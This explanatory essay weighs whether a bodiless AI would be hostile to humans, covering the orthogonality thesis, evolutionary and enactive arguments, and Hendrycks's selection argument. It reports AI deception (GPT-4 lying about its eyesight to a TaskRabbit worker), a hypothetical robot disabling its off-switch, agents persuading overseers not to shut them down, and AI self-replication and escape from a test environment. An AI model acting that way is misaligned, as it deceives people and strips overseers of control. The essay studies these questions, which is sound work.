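# Would an AI without a body or biological kinship be hostile to humans?

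## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as writing, planning and solving problems. Researchers have long disagreed about how a very capable AI would treat humans, and part of the disagreement is about what it would lack. Humans get hungry, feel pain, fear death, and grow up among relatives who share their genes. An AI has no body to keep alive and no human relatives. Some people conclude that it would have no reason to be hostile, since hostility in humans and other animals grew out of competition for food, mates and survival. Others reply that affection grew out of the same history, so an AI would lack that too and might harm people while doing something else.

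The two camps often use the same words for different things. "Hostile", "intelligent", "want" and "body" all cause trouble, and "hostile" causes the most.

### Three meanings of "hostile"

Malice is wanting to harm people for its own sake. A man acts with malice when he starts a fight with a stranger in a bar because he is angry and wants to hurt him. Instrumental conflict is harming or opposing people because they stand in the way of some other goal. A contract killer may feel nothing about his victim but kills him to collect a fee. Both examples come from JoVE's *Aggression*, a teaching page on social psychology, which uses them to illustrate what psychologists call hostile and instrumental aggression.

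Indifference means giving people's welfare no weight, for or against. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known example in a public question-and-answer session, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project floods a valley with an anthill in it. He does not hate the ants, and they are not obstructing him, but they live in the area that will be flooded. Hawking argued that the real risk from AI "isn't malice but competence".

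These meanings overlap. A textbook from Central New Mexico Community College places hostile and instrumental aggression at opposite ends of a continuum, because nearly all aggression serves some need of the aggressor; the man in the bar may also want to impress his friends. Indifference is not an act, and whether the engineer's indifference harms the ants depends on what else he wants. They coexist until he needs the valley. People who care about each other can also come into conflict, as when a family fights over an inheritance.

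Many disputes about AI come from confusing these meanings. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI never had to evolve, and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the Facebook argument that followed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with a toy decision problem. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby has some small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody designed the robot to hate people or love power. Russell said his opponents were "completely missing the point",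 and LeCun said the same of Russell's side.

Both sides were right up to a point. Zador and LeCun had denied that a machine would have a built-in wish to dominate. Such a wish is a motive aimed at other people, though not quite malice, since a tyrant may care more about obedience than suffering. Russell's robot has no such motive. His example describes instrumental conflict, which is compatible with their claim about instincts. Yoshua Bengio, a third computer scientist, drew out a narrower disagreement about whether designers can give a powerful machine objectives that leave no dangerous gap between what they asked for and what they meant. LeCun thought simple safeguards would be enough, while Russell thought the problem was unsolved and perhaps intractable. Bengio found it unclear whether anyone could be sure, but thought it reasonable to hope for a solution.

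The same confusion came up when the psychologist Steven Pinker debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker mocked the idea of an intelligent tool with an "alpha-male lust for domination". Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that the people he was answering had never relied on that idea.

### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

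In ordinary speech, "intelligent" often suggests good sense, even wisdom. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and found no standard one. A few tie intelligence to survival. The psychologist A. Anastasi, for instance, defined it as the combination of abilities required for survival and advancement within a culture, a definition that would hardly fit a mind with nothing to survive. But most of the definitions describe a property that an agent (anything that acts towards goals) has when it interacts with its surroundings, and they measure that property by the agent's success. Legg and Hutter condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts theirs among the definitions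 closest to a consensus.

Writers who disagree about the danger of AI mostly agree on what "intelligence" means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the danger is serious, uses the word in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Pinker, who doesn't think the danger is serious, defines it as the ability to find new means to a goal, and adds that the goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" (quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords*, 2016). Intelligence can therefore mean skill at finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. Because this is only a choice of definition, it cannot show whether intelligent minds tend to be kind.

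A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. A goal can be both. In an example from the University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, a person may want a dog both for its own sake and as a means to companionship. Bostrom's example of filing a tax return is more purely instrumental. Hardly anyone has an urge to file, but most adults do, because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they care about. Without that trouble, they would no longer want to file.

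The distinction between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means matters most for survival. People usually value staying alive for its own sake, and they also need to be alive to do anything else. Bostrom points out that a machine might not value its own existence for its own sake but still have reason to keep existing so that it can finish its work. Someone who says that a computer has no wish to survive may therefore not be contradicting someone who says that any capable AI would try to survive.

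The word "drive" is ambiguous in the same way. Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, used "basic drives" to mean tendencies that an advanced AI will show unless its designers counteract them. Bostrom dislikes the term because it suggests a felt urge, like hunger, which willpower may or may not resist. Omohundro's argument doesn't require such a feeling. The coffee robot "wants" the coffee only in the sense that its plans aim at getting it.

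### Two things a body does

In living creatures, felt urges come largely from having a body. Bostrom lists the motives one could expect even in an alien that had evolved: to get food and air, keep to a bearable temperature, avoid injury, disease and predators, reproduce, and protect its young. A member of a social species might also show loyalty to its group and resent those who take without giving. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Two contributors to a collection of short essays on thinking machines emphasized this difference. The psychologist Roy Baumeister (2015), in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous*, observed that living things care about what happens and that a computer does not care about survival. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, wrote that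 computers do not mind being switched off.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo describes the sort of body that would make a machine care what happens to it. Each part must depend on the other parts, all of them must depend on exchange with the surroundings, and the whole must be liable to fail. The body doesn't need a human shape. A living cell, for example, has to let nutrients in through its membrane but stay closed enough to hold together, so some things outside are good for it and others are bad. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade when it does not practise them and whose parts overheat when it does, and he suggests it might well ask whether a job could wait until tomorrow.

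By that standard, attaching a robotic arm to a present-day AI system would not give it the relevant kind of body. The system needs chips and electricity, but people look after those, and its output does nothing to maintain its own hardware.

A body also provides a means of acting, but software already has other means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, describes AI systems that search the web, write programs, make purchases online and control robots. AI systems can also act through people. In one much-repeated story, the AI model GPT-4 got past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out, by hiring a worker through the website TaskRabbit and telling him that it had poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine reports that the transcripts show a larger role for the researchers, who told the model to hire someone, gave it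 an account and a false name, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. The model did make up the excuse about its eyesight. The case shows that a program can use a person to do what it can't do itself, but it shows very little about what the program would have tried unprompted.

The phrase "without a body" makes this a question about drives, namely whether a mind that cannot starve or be injured has any reason to be hostile.

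### Where a language model's dispositions come from

An AI without a body must get its tendencies from something else. In 2012 Bostrom illustrated his argument with a machine whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on an island. Developers do not write a goal of that kind into a language model, the type of program behind today's chatbots. They train it, and the training shapes how it tends to respond.

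Developers begin with pretraining, for which they collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. The model consists largely of adjustable numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. It receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is poor, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text includes quarrels, love letters and novels, and predicting those well requires some understanding of the people in them.

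At this point the model will continue any document. If someone gives it the opening of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, it will write the assistant's next lines, so it can already serve as a crude assistant, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains. Developers then refine the assistant through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says it trains Claude during this stage to respond warmly and to have good character.

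Reinforcement learning on tasks replaces human judgement with a check that a computer can run, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Developers use this method particularly to improve mathematics and coding, and they also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reward is a number that the training software uses when it changes the weights, not food or pleasure. Behaviour that raises the number becomes more common, whether or not the developers intended it. Anthropic leaves open whether this later training gives a model goals beyond those of the assistant it portrays, and notes that the amount of such training grew substantially during 2025.

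Finally, developers connect the model to tools. Extra software, known as scaffolding, lets it keep notes, browse the web, operate a computer, and repeatedly plan, act and check the result. The industry calls the combination an agent. Its user usually sets the goal in plain language, for example to find and book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. That goal may last only ten minutes. If a colleague objects to the booking or a website blocks the agent, its response depends on the dispositions it acquired in training.

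The model never goes hungry or competes for a mate, but people take part in nearly every stage of its training and use. They write the text it learns from, judge its answers and give it instructions.

### Five views

The debate includes five views about what such a system would want. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, and Zador and LeCun, in *Scientific American*, hold that a mind without evolved drives would have no reason for hostility. Bostrom holds that intelligence guarantees no particular goal, so a very capable machine might want almost anything. Russell uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee to argue that an AI could harm people without hating them, because people can get in the way of nearly any aim. A fourth view is that care for others grew out of kinship and social life among animals, so a machine will have it only if somebody builds it in. A fifth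 is that an AI trained on human writing will have picked up human motives along with the language.

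## The view that a mind without evolved drives would have no reason for hostility

People who hold this view rely on one of two arguments. The evolutionary argument is that natural selection gave primates an urge to dominate, and since AI has no such history, there is no reason to expect the urge in a machine. The enactive argument, which comes from a school of cognitive science, is that a thing has something at stake only if it must constantly rebuild itself to keep existing. Today's AI doesn't rebuild itself this way, so by this argument it wants nothing.

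The two arguments can give opposite answers. According to the enactive argument, a robot that had to maintain itself would want things even if it had not evolved. A computer virus that had spread and mutated for years would have an evolutionary past but no body to maintain.

### Intelligence without ambition

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that reasoning is distinct from the goals it serves. Natural selection is a competition, and in the brains it produced in our species, reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but reasoning does not require those goals. He therefore rejects an inference many people find natural, that because humans used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate other animals, a mind far more intelligent than ours would do the same to us. In his earlier essay, Pinker traced despots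 and serial killers to "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He also found it telling that prophets of disaster seldom imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

Zador and LeCun, in Scientific American, compare intelligence to horns. Both can help an animal survive and win rank, but neither makes it want to fight. They think people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our often violent ancestors. Their claim is only about an AI's motives, and they still expect people to use AI as a weapon and expect it to eliminate jobs.

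The strongest form of the argument puts the burden of proof on those who expect hostility. Rage and jealousy depend on particular circuits and hormones, and such complex machinery appears only when some process builds it. On this view, becoming more powerful would no more make a computer crave power than it would make it digest food, so anyone who expects the craving should be able to explain what would cause it.

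### Elephants, orangutans and hens

Zador and LeCun support their claim with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and though males sometimes fight over females, the females do not seek dominance. Males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but offer no data.

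The comparison refutes the idea that intelligence alone makes an animal domineering, since one intelligent animal without the trait is enough to disprove it. It is weaker evidence that testosterone is the cause. Female African savannah elephants, unlike their Asian relatives, have a clear rank order, based largely on age. Hens have one too, and the phrase "pecking order" comes from research on them. In humans, studies have found only a weak link between testosterone levels and aggression, and competition can itself raise testosterone.

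By Zador and LeCun's own explanation, male elephants fight because the winner gets something the loser goes without. This suggests that such rivalry, more than hormones, may produce the urge to dominate. If it does, an AI's lack of hormones matters less than whether it will face a similar contest.

The animal evidence is also about rank within a species, so it doesn't show how animals treat other species. Female elephants, for example, can get along well with one another and still trample a farmer's crops.

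### Drives that did not evolve

A machine without evolved drives might still have drives from another source. Pinker's own theory of mind allows for this. He follows the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of feedback and control, in treating purpose as a kind of control, in which a system compares its current state with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this in a simple way, though it did not evolve.

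Pinker would answer that people choose the thermostat's goal, and that they will choose an AI's goals too. But then the reassurance depends on the quality of the engineering and no longer on the AI's lack of evolved drives. He does have a case for trusting the engineering, since developers test and correct their products as they go, as the makers of table saws and cars have done. In advanced societies, death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century.

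Some of Pinker's supporting points are now out of date. In 2015 he expected plenty of time for correction because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". In 2019 he described systems that could handle only problems requiring no stepwise or abstract reasoning, and he argued that an AI seeking power would remain a brain in a vat unless people helped it. Today's agents plan over many steps, and developers already connect them to the web.

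In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who has defended the evolutionary argument at length, states a premise it depends on. He says that a desire for dominance or self-preservation must come either from programmers who put it in directly or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Training a language model is neither of these, since nobody writes the model's dispositions line by line and no population of rival models has to breed. Yet training can strengthen behaviour that nobody had in mind. That does not show that it produces a wish to dominate, but it makes training a third possible source, which an argument about evolution alone can't rule out.

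In *I Think, Therefore AI*, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015) predicted that thinking machines would be "hungry for power", and pointed to governments and corporations as ambitious things that people had already built to serve them. Corporations have no evolved motives of their own, but the people who direct them do, so they are not a clean example of ambition without such motives.

### Selection among AI systems

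Zador and LeCun's premise describes the past, and some researchers think it will not hold in the future. Natural selection can occur without genes or living bodies. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three. Developers produce many different systems, some spread while others disappear, and new systems keep features of the successful ones.

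Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, uses a story about business to illustrate what might follow. Companies give AI agents tasks along with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may rarely break the law, but it has every option a law-abiding agent has and a few more, so it tends to do better. Competitors copy the change or fall behind. After months without a serious mistake, companies remove human checks to save money. Agents that talk their overseers out of switching them off, or that become essential to a power grid, last longer than agents that don't. Once AIs design their successors, many generations could pass in minutes.

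Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it has no motivation to cooperate with humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, applies the word to any trait that expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. One example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Such an AI might be doing exactly what its users asked. Both works describe dangers from indifference and instrumental conflict, so even if Hendrycks is right, he has not shown that selection would produce malice.

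The main reply is that breeding is also selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. In the clearest cases of natural selection, small variations build up along separate lines of descent, and nobody directs the process. AI companies borrow ideas from competitors and replace whole designs at once, and their engineers have some idea of what a change will do. They also decide which systems to keep.

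Boudry's favourite comparison for AI is dog breeding. As he explains in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, owners put down dogs that attack people, or at least do not let them breed. Breeders who wanted dogs that attack other animals got those too. If customers and regulators want obedient AI, even ruthless competition between companies could favour obedience. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. They think such AIs would face the kind of competition that shaped animals and could be a grave danger.

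In Hendrycks's story, the very fast generations come only after AIs have begun to build and copy themselves with little supervision, when people have already lost much of their control. In the earlier stages, people still do the choosing. For example, the company with the law-breaking agent gets what it wanted, so the trouble starts with the company's own wishes.

In 2026, a further dispute arose over how secure human control is. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They worry that AI is moving from the first towards the second.

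Tierra, a program Boudry describes, is already a small ecosystem of this sort. Its digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no human chooses which ones survive. Over many generations, parasites appeared, then parasites of the parasites, along with forms of deception. Tierra is good evidence that selection in software can produce ruthless strategies. But its organisms could copy themselves from the start, and they live in a sealed environment.

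The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that its tests are coding problems set by humans, so humans still determine which agents have descendants.

The two sides also disagree about how well the comparison with domestic animals holds. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which has allowed humans to control other animals. Boudry answers that people have selected chess computers for strength for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so it would be easy to control however well it played. An agent that can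 write software and operate a computer would be a better test.

Another worry is that many people now modify and copy AI systems, and some of them may prefer a system that evades filters or keeps users hooked. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced the many kinds of dog, and that someone who breeds an AI for a bad purpose is like a tobacco company designing a more addictive cigarette. The cigarette comparison shows that the AI's breeder is to blame, but it is less reassuring about the harm, since cigarettes kill many people.

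The hardest objection for Boudry comes from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, dogs did not know they were being tested, so a dog that behaved well in front of its breeder would usually behave well elsewhere. A capable AI might recognise a test, and selecting for good behaviour under testing could then favour systems that behave well only under testing. The history of dog breeding can't show whether current systems do this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

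AI systems could also escape. Müller and colleagues cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and other work in which they exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. The researchers acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say that it could make an ecosystem possible. Copying meets only part of Lewontin's definition, which also requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect their survival.

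If that happened, attempts to delete them could make matters worse by leaving behind the programs best at surviving deletion, much as the widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, and thinks that some AIs will probably go feral one day. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He also expects obedient AIs to help hunt down the feral ones, which depends on the obedient AIs being at least roughly as capable.

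Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the paper, Müller and his co-authors go further and call for absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026) note in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no agreed measurements for deciding when a breeder scenario has turned into an ecosystem.

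The evolutionary argument is therefore a good reason not to expect an AI to want to dominate, but only as long as people decide which systems survive and can tell what they are choosing.

### Why a living cell has something at stake

The evolutionary argument doesn't rule out an engineer giving a machine a wish to survive. The enactive argument, which goes back to the Chilean scientists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, implies that this would be much harder than writing a goal into a program. Maturana and Varela coined "autopoiesis", or self-making, for what a living cell does.

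A cell constantly loses molecules as they break down or its chemistry uses them up. Luisi, a professor emeritus at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zürich, explains that the cell survives these losses because it regenerates its components from inside its own boundary. Those components include the boundary itself, a thin membrane that keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. The reactions and the membrane therefore can't last without each other.

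This loop can't run by itself, because making new parts takes matter and energy from outside. According to Quanta Magazine, Di Paolo noticed in 2005 that this need to take things in conflicts with the cell's need to stay closed and distinct. No fixed degree of openness works for long, so the cell has to keep adjusting what it lets through, based on its own state and the conditions around it.

In the enactive account, things matter to an organism because it has to keep remaking itself and could fail. A bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of sugar, though nobody gave it that goal. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it needs food to keep remaking itself, and nothing would be better or worse for the bacterium if it could not fail.

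Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, extends the idea beyond cells. He calls a system autonomous when its processes form a closed loop of this kind, and he says the hallmark of cognition is making sense of the world according to one's own needs.

A language model has no such loop. According to Quanta Magazine, it would have one only if its output created and maintained the model itself, so that the wrong words would threaten its existence. While a chatbot is in use, giving bad advice doesn't change its weights. Training comes a little closer, because bad answers do lead to changes in the weights. But the developers' software makes those changes, and the weights would not decay if that software stopped running.

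With his overheating robot, Di Paolo tries to imagine a machine that does have the loop. The robot cools down and recharges using skills that it keeps up by practice, so each job it accepts has some downside for the robot. Di Paolo concludes that it would not put its owner's goals ahead of its own existence. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars and tell them to go instead.

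This conflicts with a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to do what people asked. In the enactive account, survival can't be a subgoal, because a creature has to care about existing before it can care about anything else. However, Hinton is predicting how a system will act, while Di Paolo is describing what it would take for the system to care.

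The enactive argument is thus reassuring about today's AI but worrying about a machine with a living body, which would put itself first. That would not necessarily make it hostile, since a snail also maintains itself without trying to dominate others. Di Paolo's robot mainly wants to postpone its tasks, but it would come into conflict with people if they needed the same electricity or tried to switch it off.

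### Acting without caring

One can accept everything the enactive account says about cells and still reject its theory of what wanting is. People want many things that do nothing to keep them alive, and a hunger striker wants something enough to starve for it. Enactive theorists reply that new kinds of autonomy build on the basic one. Di Paolo discusses whether a habit could count as an autonomous identity beyond the organism. If it could, someone might ask whether a self-sustaining pattern of activity in software could too. He does not claim that such a pattern exists in a language model.

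A theory of wanting also does not settle what a system will do. A virus has no metabolism and does not make its own parts, so it is not autopoietic. Boudry remarks that a virus can still cause havoc, even though it may not want to kill you.

Boudry makes a similar argument about AI without relying on a body. Evolved creatures, he writes, have drives that persist across situations and belong to a single self, while a program's "goals" are narrow targets that depend on context. He also argues that deception requires a beneficiary. A moth with misleading markings on its wings understands nothing, but its genes spread because the markings work. In his view, a deployed language model has no such stake in whether anyone believes it, so it produces only the appearance of deception.

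This fits poorly with Boudry's other claim that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If they do, whether people notice a deception affects which behaviour survives into the next model. This pressure is far from giving the model a self-interest, and it may well make models more honest, but it would not correct a deception that nobody detected.

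Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying when a system can imitate deceptive people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that current systems want to survive, told Quanta Magazine that giving them access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

Behaviour is likely to last longer when a system cares about something than when it only acts as if it cared. A system playing a part may stop when the conversation ends or the instructions change, whereas a creature that cares about its survival does so in every situation. Boudry relies on this difference when he says that a language model with nothing to do will just sit there. One of his readers objected that people now give agents tasks, that the tasks are getting longer, and that agents with stable goals may not be far off. Another pointed to July 2026,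 when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This reader thought the agents had no malice or ego, and took the break-in as evidence that a system can oppose people without them.

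## The view that intelligence guarantees no particular goal

Pinker, Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Nick Bostrom makes the broader claim that intelligence does not bring any particular goal, including kindness. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, which compares intelligence and goals to two lines at a right angle, where a point can move along one without moving along the other.

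Bostrom asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. He describes the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". A brilliant machine's only final goal might therefore be to calculate the digits of pi, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

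Bostrom's "more or less" allows for a few exceptions, which he treats as minor. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, which may take some intelligence. And an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

"In principle" is a bigger qualification, because the thesis is about which agents are logically possible. Bostrom warns in a footnote that people who knew how to build a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field) would not necessarily find it easy to give it a chosen goal.

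### Less human than an alien

Bostrom thinks people underestimate how much minds could differ, because they have met only human ones. In his example, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had very similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds, though the two seem very different to us. Their brains had the same layers and the same types of neuron, and someone looking at them side by side might not know whose was whose.

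He borrows an example of the resulting mistake from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether a giant insect would. People who expect a computer to crave power or feel compassion may be making the same mistake.

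An alien would have evolved, so it would probably share some motives with other animals. An AI need not share any, and Bostrom concludes that it could be "far less human-like in its motivations than a space alien".

This view describes how strange an AI could be, not how strange it will be. Bostrom himself notes that a detailed digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Builders also start from something human when they train a model on human writing.

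### Why the thesis does not depend on Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. For example, believing that the house is on fire makes people run outside only if they want to live. If Hume was right, an AI could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. This is one reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it.

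Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could hold without it. An AI might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent but never acquire those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

The philosopher John Danaher weighed these replies in a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). He expects a firm believer in moral truths to reject the idea of an overriding desire, because moral beliefs are the ones most likely to override everything else. He finds it hard to imagine a mind with nothing like beliefs or desires. He finds it harder to dismiss the possibility that an AI would never acquire the relevant beliefs. People would presumably build AIs to form true beliefs, but an AI could be very good at getting what it wants without forming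 true beliefs about morality.

This reply works because Bostrom uses "intelligence" only for skill at finding means to ends, which leaves out much of what philosophers have meant by "rationality". The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says that such a man could still plan superbly. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would obey, a machine could be very powerful without being able to grasp them.

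*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on how to govern AI systems, also defends the separation between intelligence and goals. It defines intelligence as accepting a goal and pursuing it well, and wisdom as asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. It concedes that the boundary between the two isn't sharp.

Defining intelligence so narrowly makes the thesis easier to defend, but the thesis then does not apply to a machine that has wisdom as well as skill.

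### Armstrong's narrower version

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gave the most detailed defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He begins by noting that Einstein was a humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Ted Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician, became a murderer. High intelligence doesn't seem to have had much effect on their ethics.

Armstrong then concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wanted to be much less capable would not stay capable for long. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take the agent twenty years to look up. He claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other final goal, and argues for this in three steps.

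Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory. If someone can measure how far a goal has been achieved and reward an agent accordingly, then AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeker, would pursue that goal about as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking a being with similar powers to design a practical AI that shares its goal. If the being could succeed, then a practical AI with that goal is possible. Anyone who disagrees must believe that for some goals no form of training or evolution could produce a capable agent, and that a whole society would fail even after working on the problem for a million years. That is hard to believe, but the argument is not a proof, because someone who thinks the AI is impossible will also think that the designer would fail.

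Armstrong thinks that if people can build an AI of roughly human ability at all, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had, including the goals of saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed watching torture. He suggests several ways to extend this range. A person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything the gunman wants, and the threat doesn't make him less intelligent. A designer could similarly build a machine in which a simple part checks progress towards a goal and punishes the intelligent part when it falls short.

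Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart someone else's plans, even after that person has died. This goal is very close to malice, so the orthogonality thesis does not rule out a malicious AI, though it gives no special reason to expect one.

Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable at the last step, to superhuman AI. People might create such an AI indirectly, for instance by letting a lesser one improve itself, and that process might be unable to produce some goals. He calls it "convergence" if every superintelligence that humans designed would end up with one of a few goals, and "incompleteness" for the weaker possibility that large categories of goals would be out of reach.

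He finds convergence very unlikely. Designers usually want their creation to keep the goal they gave it, and convergence would have to happen despite their efforts, even if they expected it. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. A human-level AI could ask the oracle which action would best serve the AI's goal, then take that action. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Someone who believes in convergence must therefore deny that anyone could build an oracle.

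Armstrong admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker. One of his arguments relies on a committee of human-level AIs supervising a superintelligence, and it fails if the superintelligence can fool any committee. For AIs that people could actually build, he claims only to have made the thesis more likely, and he settles for the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. He concludes that designers can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals and will have to work on the goals directly.

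### What the thesis does not predict

On this view, an AI with any level of intelligence could have any goal. This doesn't imply that every goal is equally easy to give an AI, or that developers choose goals at random. Some goals might even be more common among more intelligent AIs.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an AI with any level of intelligence could have any goal. People also make two similar claims that are not part of the thesis: that every pairing of intelligence and goal is equally easy to build, and that the pairing we get will be random.

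Bostrom thinks some goals would be easier to give an AI than others, and that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis lists among the flaws in Bostrom's analysis the view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to build into a machine. The thesis that intelligence guarantees no particular goal could be true whichever of them is right.

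Bostrom says we can predict an AI's goals from what its designers want if they are competent, and he doesn't claim that the goals will be random. Armstrong likewise expects developers to aim for a narrow range of goals. They may fail to get exactly those goals, but the result is usually close to what they intended.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of a "switcheroo", in which they defend the modest claim that a hostile AI is possible, then rely on a much stronger claim when they discuss how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the orthogonality thesis as a forecast.

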